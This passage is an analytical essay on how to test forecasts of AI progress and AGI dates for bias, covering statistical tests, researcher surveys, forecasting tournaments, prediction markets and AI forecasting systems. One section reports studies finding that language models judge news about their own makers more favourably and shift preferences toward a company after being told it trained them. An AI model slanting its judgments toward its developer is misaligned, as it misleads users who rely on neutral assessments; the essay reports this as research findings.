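Critics suspect that people pick the comparison that gives the date they already believe. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart spread because it lends "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". In 2025 many readers thought the chart confirmed that AGI was less than five years away, while Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

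Laplace's rule shows how easily a forecaster can move the date without noticing. Just after a breakthrough, an enthusiast can declare a new era and restart the count at zero, which makes the median wait one year. This leaves out the earlier decades of failure, which would have made the forecast later. Someone who did this after the expert systems of the 1980s would have been wrong.

The defence is that some restarts are justified. Developers now train models with vastly more computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, so failures from that decade are weak evidence about the chance of success today. A forecaster can also check a comparison against data. METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential curve to its time-horizon results from 2019 to 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The time horizon has since grown at least that fast, so the trend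 has held for the kind of task METR measures, but this doesn't establish that it leads to AGI.

Years without AGI can also count against a comparison. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's rule and to Davidson's version with a first-year chance of 1 in 300. Laplace's rule gave about a 1.4% chance that 70 years would pass without AGI, and Davidson's version gave 81%. After those 70 years, the forecaster should give Laplace's rule less than 2% of the weight. The same test can't settle when to start the count, because a rule that starts in 2020 makes no prediction about earlier years and has been tested for only six.

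### Limiting the choice

Forecasters have less room to pick a convenient comparison if they fix it before calculating the date. In its January update, METR added and removed tasks without a rigid selection rule, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and it published both figures. But a fixed set of tasks would soon have become useless, because models were solving nearly all of them. The best compromise is probably to fix the rule for choosing new tasks rather than the tasks themselves.

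Averaging over several comparisons makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them. If a forecaster gives equal weight to the three start dates for Laplace's rule, the combined median is 2045. If she gives 60% to 1956 and 20% to each of the others, it is 2061. The weights are arbitrary too, but this change in them moves the median by only 16 years, compared with 64 years for the choice of start date. Davidson admits that he set his own weights by intuition.

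He also published the results of changing each input and a tool that lets readers enter their own. This is the most useful remedy, because a reader who disagrees about the start date can see how much a different one changes the forecast. Readers can't do this with a price of 45 cents on Kalshi, because traders don't have to disclose what they compared AGI with.

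## How a forecaster would test for bias

A motive for publishing an early date, or a convenient choice of comparison, is a reason to suspect bias. Measuring bias requires a set of forecasts, their outcomes, and a way to distinguish systematic error from bad luck. Economists have had such tests for growth and inflation forecasts since the 1960s. Most of these tests work for AI questions that resolve within a year or two, but not for the date of AGI.

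### The same question on the same day

The simplest test removes the differences in wording and timing that spoil most comparisons of AGI dates. An organiser writes one question, with one definition and one deadline, and puts it to AI researchers, superforecasters and campaigners on the same day. She also records the market price that day. For each question *i* she subtracts the market's probability from a group's:

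*dᵢ* = *Fᵢ* − *Mᵢ*.

If a forecaster compares the group with the market on *n* unrelated questions, the average difference between their forecasts has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. An average more than about two standard errors from zero means that the group and the market differ systematically.

So far she has measured only the gap. Once the questions resolve, she can replace each probability with the size of its error and repeat the calculation, which is roughly what economists call a Diebold–Mariano test. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) used this test to compare Kalshi with Bloomberg's survey of economists. Kalshi's median forecast of headline inflation missed by 0.063 percentage points on average and the survey by 0.081, a difference significant only at the 10% level. For core inflation and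 unemployment, neither was significantly better.

Matching the dates of forecasts is difficult. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems, but warns that their dates differ, and it includes expert forecasts for only six events. Even a few days' difference can matter. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, found that market forecasts of American economic data were slightly more accurate than a survey of economists, but traders bet on the morning of each release and the economists had answered up to a week earlier.

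### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The standard test for bias comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It needs a list of past forecasts *F* and outcomes *Y*, and fits the line

*Y* = *a* + *bF* + error.

A good forecaster should have an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1, and the test is whether the data are consistent with both at once. For a yes-or-no question, *Y* is 1 or 0 and *F* is a probability.

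The slope can show a fault even when the average error is zero. Suppose a forecaster gives half of her events a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second happen. Her average error is zero, because she expected half of the events to happen and half did. But her slope is 0.5 and her intercept is 0.25, because her probabilities are too extreme.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also split a forecaster's mean squared error into three parts:

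(average error)² + (1 − *b*)² × variance of *F* + unexplained variance.

They tried this on forecasts of American output from 1953 to 1963. One forecaster's predictions were too low by about $11 billion on average, and bias made up 39% of the squared error. Another's were within $2 billion on average, so bias made up only 5%, but the slope accounted for 55%. Each record had just eleven observations, which is enough to reveal only a large bias, and only if the errors are not all due to the same cause.

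### Ten questions and one earthquake

The questions, forecasts and outcomes in this table are invented. All ten questions have a deadline at the end of 2027, and the group's and the market's forecasts are from the same day in January.

| Invented question | Group | Market | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of using a leading model falls by 90% | 80% | 65% | Yes |
| An AI system finishes a three-month software project alone | 75% | 65% | No |
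| A company trains a model with ten times the record computing power | 70% | 60% | No |
| An AI agent runs an online shop at a profit for six months | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| AI handles half of all calls to a large bank | 65% | 60% | No |
| A novel written by AI sells 100,000 copies | 60% | 45% | No |
| A robot assembles a wardrobe from the printed instructions | 60% | 50% | No |
| Driverless taxis operate in 100 cities | 50% | 40% | No |
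| A household robot goes on sale for under $5,000 | 40% | 30% | No |
| An AI system designs a processor that goes into production | 30% | 30% | No |

The group expected six of the ten events to happen and two did, so its forecasts look 40 percentage points too high, meaning it seems to have expected the events much too early. If, for simplicity, each event had the group's average probability of 60%, and the events were independent, two or fewer would happen only 1.2% of the time. Most researchers would call that significant evidence of bias.

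Now suppose that an earthquake in Taiwan stopped chip production in February, and that the group had correctly put the chance of a chip shortage at 25%, and the chance of each event at 75% without a shortage and 15% with one. Each event still has a 60% chance overall. But an unbiased group would now do this badly, with two or fewer events coming true, 21% of the time, almost always because of a shortage.

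Any two outcomes in this example have a correlation of 0.28. As with traders whose errors are correlated, the questions together provide only about as much information as three independent ones. A thousand questions about 2027 would provide less information than four independent ones. More questions about the same year barely help, so the forecaster needs questions from many different years.

The comparison with the market depends on the same earthquake. The market was more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.23 against the group's 0.28. If the chips had arrived and the first eight events had happened, the group would have been more accurate, with an error of 0.12 against the market's 0.19.

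Real AI forecasts have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that some experts would count all the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated failure. If they are right, a test for bias should treat those misses as little more than a single observation.

### Whether the experts add anything to the price

A biased forecast can still contain information that traders have missed. To find out, Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, put two forecasts into the same regression:

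*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*F* + *b*₂*M* + error.

The coefficient *b*₁ is the weight on the expert forecast, and *b*₂ is the weight on the market price. If either is zero, that forecast adds nothing to the other. If both are above zero, a reader should combine the two forecasts. The intercept absorbs any constant bias, so the expert forecast could get all the weight even if it were always 20 points too high.

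Gürkaynak and Wolfers ran this regression on 153 releases of economic data. The market's forecast got a weight of 1.25 and the survey's got −0.24, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The San Francisco Fed's *New Uses for New Macro Derivatives* concludes that the survey adds no useful information to the market's forecast. The weights differ widely even though the two forecasts were almost equally accurate, probably in part because the traders had later information.

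Experts can get a negative weight even when their forecasts are useful. Fair and Shiller explain how, and their example fits AI well. Suppose researchers answer on Monday, important news arrives on Tuesday, and by Wednesday the price reflects only a third of it. The gap between the price and the researchers' answer is then a third of the news's full effect, so the best forecast is three times the price minus twice the researchers' answer. The researchers' weight is negative only because they answered before the news arrived.

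The regression also fails when the two forecasts are nearly the same. Fair and Shiller could not separate the forecasts of two commercial firms for this reason. The same problem would arise if traders read expert surveys or experts checked Metaculus before answering.

### Revisions before the outcome

It is possible to test how someone changes her mind without waiting for AGI. If she expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it now. Her probability *p* of AGI by a fixed date should therefore stay the same on average:

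expected *p* next month = *p* today.

The forecaster needs regular forecasts on one unchanged question. They average the monthly changes and check whether earlier changes, or news that was already public, predict later ones.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to detect people who change their minds too much. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). A rational forecaster's movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty, so movement should average 0.25 for someone who starts at 50% and ends up certain. More than 3,000 forecasters of political events showed 20% more movement than they should have. Prices for sports bets on Betfair passed the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed short-lived noise.

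They recommend the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which means at least a dozen resolved questions even if all start at 50%. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 went from 48% to 44% to 45% between March and June 2026, a total movement of 0.0017. At that pace, reaching 3 would take more than four centuries.

These tests can mislead when applied to AGI. The probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date should stay level on average across all possible futures, including those in which AGI arrives. But if a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance each year and learns nothing except that it has not arrived, that probability should fall each year, even if the forecaster is unbiased.

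| Start of year, still no AGI | Chance by end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 65% | Mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 61% | Mid-2034 |
| 2030 | 52% | Mid-2036 |
| 2032 | 41% | Mid-2038 |

In January 2027 she gives 65%. By the following January, there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived and her forecast has risen to 100%, and a 90% chance that it has not and her forecast has fallen to 61%. The weighted average is 65%, as the rule requires. But anyone who looks only at the years without AGI sees a steady fall, and could wrongly conclude that she was slowly admitting a mistake.

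The median year has no such balance. It moves a full year later every year in the table, although she never changes her opinion. Each year without AGI removes the earliest part of her distribution, so the halfway point of what remains comes later. The Metaculus median, however, moved earlier in the months to July 2026, so its users must have seen enough encouraging news to outweigh this drift.

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test also doesn't work on a series of forecast dates. They prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Forecasters should therefore publish a probability for a fixed year as well as a median date.

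### Working back to the forecaster's costs

A forecaster may give a biased date because she thinks a late warning is worse than an early one. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, assume that the forecaster is rational and work out how she would have to weigh overestimates against underestimates to make the errors she did.

In the simplest version, a forecaster who doesn't consider late and early warnings equally bad publishes a date at some percentile of her distribution other than the median. Let *w* be the probability she gives to the event happening before that date. The share of events that happened before her published dates is an estimate of *w*. If three milestones out of twelve did so, the estimate is 25%, which fits someone who considers late warnings three times as bad as early ones. But the 95% range runs from about 0% to just under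 50%, so twelve milestones are barely enough to rule out that she considers them equally bad.

Some value of *w* will fit almost any forecasting record, so an estimate of *w* can't by itself show that a forecaster is irrational. A test also needs information she had when she made each forecast, such as whether a major model had just come out. If 10% of events happened before her predicted date when she forecast just after a release, and 40% did when she forecast in a quiet month, no single value of *w* explains both rates.

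In their later work on growth forecasts, Elliott and colleagues examined 108 professional forecasters with at least 20 forecasts each. Assuming that forecasters considered predicting too high as bad as predicting too low, 29 of the 108 failed the test for bias, but only about 5% failed when one error could be worse than the other, which is what chance would produce. They warn that the second test is weak with so few forecasts per person, so some who passed may have been poor forecasters.

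### Public dates and private answers

To find out whether incentives affect a published date, an organiser could ask the same forecasters for an anonymous answer, or look at their private bets. The average of each person's public probability minus their private one measures the bias. To avoid asking anyone twice, she could also randomly assign half of the researchers at a conference to sign their answers and the rest to answer anonymously. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂), where *s* is the standard deviation of a group's answers and *n* is the group's size.

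Anonymity may not change forecasts much. The growth forecasters in Elliott and colleagues' data were anonymous to the public, but they plausibly just reported the forecasts they gave their clients. The method is also least useful for the people who matter most, the chief executives of the leading AI companies, because there are so few of them that they would be easy to identify. Their private bets would be hard to interpret too, since someone with a fortune in AI shares might bet against AGI as insurance. And if a public date differed from a private one, the difference would reveal a slant but not which date was closer to the truth.

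### Why the date of AGI resists testing

All the tests that compare forecasts with outcomes need many outcomes, and AGI is one event. When 2,778 researchers forecast its date, their forecasts are all about the same outcome, so a larger survey doesn't help.

People may not agree on that outcome either. If Greg Brockman was right that OpenAI had reached AGI by September 2026, the Metaculus median was about four years too late. If he was wrong, several of the boldest forecasts were too early. A careful tester would have to calculate the bias under each assumption, and the two results could have opposite signs.

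The third obstacle is that a forecast of AGI by 2025 can already have failed, while a forecast of 2080 can't have failed yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose ten people each predict a different arrival year for AGI, from 2010 to 2100 at ten-year intervals, and it arrives in 2055. Half are too early and half too late, so the group is unbiased. In 2026, however, only the forecasts for 2010 and 2020 have failed, and both were too early. Anyone who studied only the failures would conclude that AI forecasters are always too optimistic.

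The remedy is to score everyone, using whole distributions. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, each forecaster's score is the probability she gave to that:

score = 1 − *F*(2026),

where *F*(2026) is her probability of AGI by then. Someone who gave 60% scores 0.40, someone who gave 5% scores 0.95, and someone who gave 0.1% scores 0.999. The evidence favours the second person over the first by more than two to one, but it hardly separates the second from the third. The years without AGI can therefore count against very early dates, but they say almost nothing about whether 2040 is a better forecast than 2080.

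### Milestones and later opinions

Short-term milestones are the most practical substitute. The organiser should fix the list before anyone forecasts, spread the deadlines over several years and choose questions that don't all depend on the same supply of chips. However, skill at forecasting milestones may not carry over to AGI. The two kinds of forecast are only loosely connected, since AI Impacts' respondents brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence far more than their dates for individual tasks.

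Another substitute is to score today's forecast against the average forecast of a well-informed panel a few years later. If an expert now gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, the panel's average in three years shouldn't be predictably higher or lower, apart from the normal decline if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this, since it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. But this method rewards anyone who can guess where opinion is heading, and it would miss a lasting bias shared by the whole panel, such as forecasts that are ten years too early both now and in 2029.

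### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems are a new comparison group. On 5 September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours.

Measuring the effect of wording may be the best use of AI forecasters in testing for bias. An organiser could give one system Kalshi's rule, Metaculus's four conditions and the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence on the same day, then repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Human panels would get bored and remember their earlier answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8.

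There is still dispute over how good these systems are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no significant difference between the best AI entry and superforecasters (p = 0.41) on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection that the human scores are out of date.

The systems may also be less independent than they look. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Good Judgment suspects, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that some AI entrants look up live prices. A system that copies the market can't be used to check it, so an organiser would have to withhold prices.

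Copying the market price can't be the full explanation, though, because nobody makes money by agreeing with the price. A developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to the Hindustan Times. But he is one of the most successful traders in Kalshi's history, so his results are weak evidence about the average system.

None of this shows skill at long-range forecasting. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and it included questions about the price of oil and the size of a hantavirus outbreak. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right. One forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement still has an edge over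 periods of years, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

A better experiment would remove all knowledge of recent decades from a model and ask it to forecast those decades. AI systems may be particularly bad at forecasting AI progress. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, and Astral Codex Ten suggests this habit may work worse for AI than extrapolating from a big idea such as scaling laws. Telling a system to assume that AGI is near doesn't help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said the system then gives higher estimates on every AI question without working out the implications.

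### Whether the models are neutral

Most of these systems run on models from companies that have a stake in early AGI. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether this affects the models' forecasts. It asked models for the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035, and varied which company's name was attached to the post they were responding to. Across 21,000 responses per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether the name was OpenAI's or another company's.

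That is good evidence against crude favouritism by those two models. It doesn't rule out general optimism about language models, which would raise the estimate whatever name was on the post.

Other experiments have found some loyalty to a model's maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models judge news stories about their own makers more favorably than stories about rivals, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. xAI's models scored 0.15. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models came to prefer Ramp AI, an invented company, after being told they were Kingo, a fictional AI it had trained. A model's preferences can therefore depend on what it has just read about its identity.

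An organiser can reduce this risk by removing company names from the questions and using models from several developers, including some with no commercial interest in AGI. She should also test every system on questions whose answers became known only after its training ended. Models from rival companies were trained on much of the same text, including years of confident predictions about AGI, so agreement among them may reflect only that shared text.

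## How forecasts that have come due turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many shorter-term predictions about AI from the past decade have come due. Since about 2021, nearly every group has underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. The record before then is more balanced, and some forecasts about things other than test scores were too optimistic. Very few of these forecasts can be used to compare experts with a market.

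### Milestones from the researcher surveys

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the forecasts in February 2023. It estimated that the researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 of the milestones by then, and judged that AI had reached 10.

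The researchers' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0 and giving every outcome a 50% probability earns 0.25, so this was respectable but not impressive. To test whether the predicted dates were consistently too early or too late, Rethink Priorities recalculated the score with every predicted wait multiplied by 1.5, which gave 0.26, and then divided by 1.5, which gave 0.29. Both scores were worse than the original, so any bias was probably small. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first.

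These figures depend heavily on judgement about what counts as reaching a milestone. Rethink Priorities' 90% range for the number reached was 7 to 15.

Alexander graded the same milestones a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers had been too early on six and too late on six. But when he graded the forecasts from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, they were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached. The respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

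| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When AI did it, by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
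| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

The poker forecast is strange, because AI had already reached that milestone three years before the 2022 survey. Respondents may have known this and assumed the question meant something harder. That doesn't explain the forecasts for five other milestones. The median forecasts put them four to ten years away, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey.

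Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable rather than a date, which would make the good result for 2016 partly luck. Someone who always answers "six years" would be right in 2016 about a milestone reached in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait.

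The direction of the errors also depended on the subject. Rethink Priorities found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers' worst forecast may turn out to be 2066 for the mathematics milestone. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. This proof may not strictly meet the milestone, which also requires AI to come up with the theorems, but the forecast now looks decades too late.

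### Metaculus and Hypermind

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with 111 questions and prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. For each, he checked where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, the true value should fall above the median half the time, and equally often in any two slices of the distribution with the same probability.

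Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But when he split them by subject, he found two errors that cancelled out. The crowd underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers in various areas of machine learning. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance.

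The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Still, the overestimates show that the crowd was not pessimistic about everything connected with AI.

The crowd was also overconfident. When a forecast turned out too optimistic, the true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, the value would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the whole range.

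Metaculus ran a smaller series of questions in late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mix of its own top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the forecasts for the 34 questions that had resolved. This is the nearest thing to a track record for AI safety experts, but their answers are mixed in with everyone else's, and a moderate bias could easily go undetected in 34 questions. An analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions in 2021, which Prieto also cites, found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

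Open Philanthropy ran the same 111 questions in parallel on Hypermind, another forecasting platform. The results could have been used to compare the two crowds, but Prieto analysed only the Metaculus forecasts.

Hypermind also hosted contests for Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, to test how well people could predict benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The true scores were far into the optimistic tail of their forecast distributions.

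### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest scored comparison between experts and superforecasters began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and paid them both for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. The tournament ended in October, a month before ChatGPT launched. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

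The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
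| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four achievements were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be that of the least likely achievement, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Events with an 8.6% chance happen fairly often, so the experts' record on these four questions is poor but not damning, while the superforecasters' is harder to excuse.

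Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The two groups were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

The climate questions help explain why experts did better on AI. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts expected more. Experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts thought machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and superforecasters said 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

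Specialists expected faster progress than generalists in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This would fit if people who are optimistic about a field tend to join it, and AI then happened to have three years of unusually fast progress. But the AI experts may instead have known more, and two fields are too few to rule that out.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than the typical member's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend. The simple methods were hard to beat partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

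The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk from AI, or of any other long-term risk it asked about. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The expert panel so far

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is newer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as collecting precise, falsifiable forecasts every month. Few of the deadlines have passed, but events have already proved several forecasts wrong.

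In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

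The experts probably underestimated progress, but it's hard to say by how much because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, which gives a 95% range of about 12% to 62% for its underlying success rate. One reader of the institute's report also pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

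Their forecasts of METR's time horizon are more informative. In spring 2026, Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked for the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

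The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. If they had used METR's 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024, they would have forecast a horizon of about 11 hours.

If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, the latest pace METR has estimated, it passed both medians within three weeks, reached eight hours in early October, and is now about 12 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon figures are extrapolated rather than measured, but the panel's end-of-year forecasts would be too high only if growth had almost stopped.

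Individual specialists have made similar mistakes. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten of her January forecasts for the year five months early. She did so because she thought AI had already proved wrong her prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look she found the case ambiguous.

Censoring skews these early results, though, in the opposite direction from old AGI forecasts. If AI reaches a score years before the panel's date, the forecast immediately counts as a miss, so most of the errors visible in the first few years of any such panel will be forecasts that were too late. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has a little of the same problem, because it asked for a year and could resolve by 2025 only if AI succeeded by then.

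### A Millennium Prize problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the panel's organisers asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, and for 2030 a quarter said at least 50% while another quarter said 10% or less.

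AI did it in about a year. In September 2026, according to Scientific American, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities, who write mathematics in a form computers can check, certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

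The panellists' written reasons suggest that those with low forecasts were misled by the slow pace of past progress, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and by the belief that language models could recombine known techniques but not invent deep new concepts. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but OpenAI's announcement came only about two months after his date. In this case, his forecast was closer than the median expert's, even though he had an incentive to exaggerate.

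Officially, however, the panel's question is still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, reads "solved" as meaning that the Clay Mathematics Institute has recognised the solution. The Clay Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The one problem solved before 2026 was recognised as solved seven years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

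Neither of the 2026 proofs can meet the 2027 deadline under those rules. A 10% forecast for 2027 therefore scores very well under the official rules (a squared error of 0.01), but very badly if the question is whether AI would do the mathematics (0.81). Some panellists had noticed the two-year rule, but anyone who took it fully into account should have said nearly 0% for 2027, as Mayland did. The median of 10% suggests that many were forecasting the proof itself, in which case they did underestimate AI. For 2030, the official answer depends on how quickly a journal publishes one of the proofs, and on the Clay Institute, whose president says it wrote the rules in a pre-AI era.

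### Experts against markets

Several crowds forecast roughly the same event at roughly the same time. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve…?* (2024) were both open in the summer of 2025. Kalshi has a ladder of real-money contracts on the prize. Octagon AI listed their prices in early 2026, and Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed them in June.

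| Forecasters | Date | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially helps, by the end of 2030 | 20% |
| Panel superforecasters | August–September 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | AI working independently solves one and a journal publishes it, before 2030 | 27% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | AI produces the whole argument itself, before 2030 | 31% |
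| Kalshi | Early 2026 | The Clay Institute awards a prize to anyone, before 2030 | 33% |
| Kalshi | June 2026 | The same | 38% |

Manifold, the play-money market, gave a higher probability than the experts, although its question had a deadline a year earlier and excluded proofs that AI had only helped with. If what has happened counts as a Yes, Manifold's traders were closest, with a squared error of 0.48 against the experts' 0.64. But the experts' question required the Clay Institute's approval, while Manifold's could be settled by a journal paper, which may account for the whole difference. Metaculus had only 18 forecasters on its question. None of the probabilities reached 50%, so the safest conclusion is that everyone was too cautious.

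The Kalshi prices are useful mainly as a test of the market. For the institute to award a prize before 2028, somebody would normally have had to publish the solution before 2026, and nobody had published one that mathematicians accepted. Yet a Yes contract for that deadline cost 16 cents in early 2026 and 13 cents in June. A trader who had read the rules could have bought No for 86 cents and expected a return of roughly 8% a year, about twice what a savings account pays, with a small risk that the institute would waive its waiting period. Only about 5,500 contracts had changed hands, so perhaps few people had looked. Polymarket's contract on the prize for 2025 attracted 228 traders and about $50,000, according to Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*.

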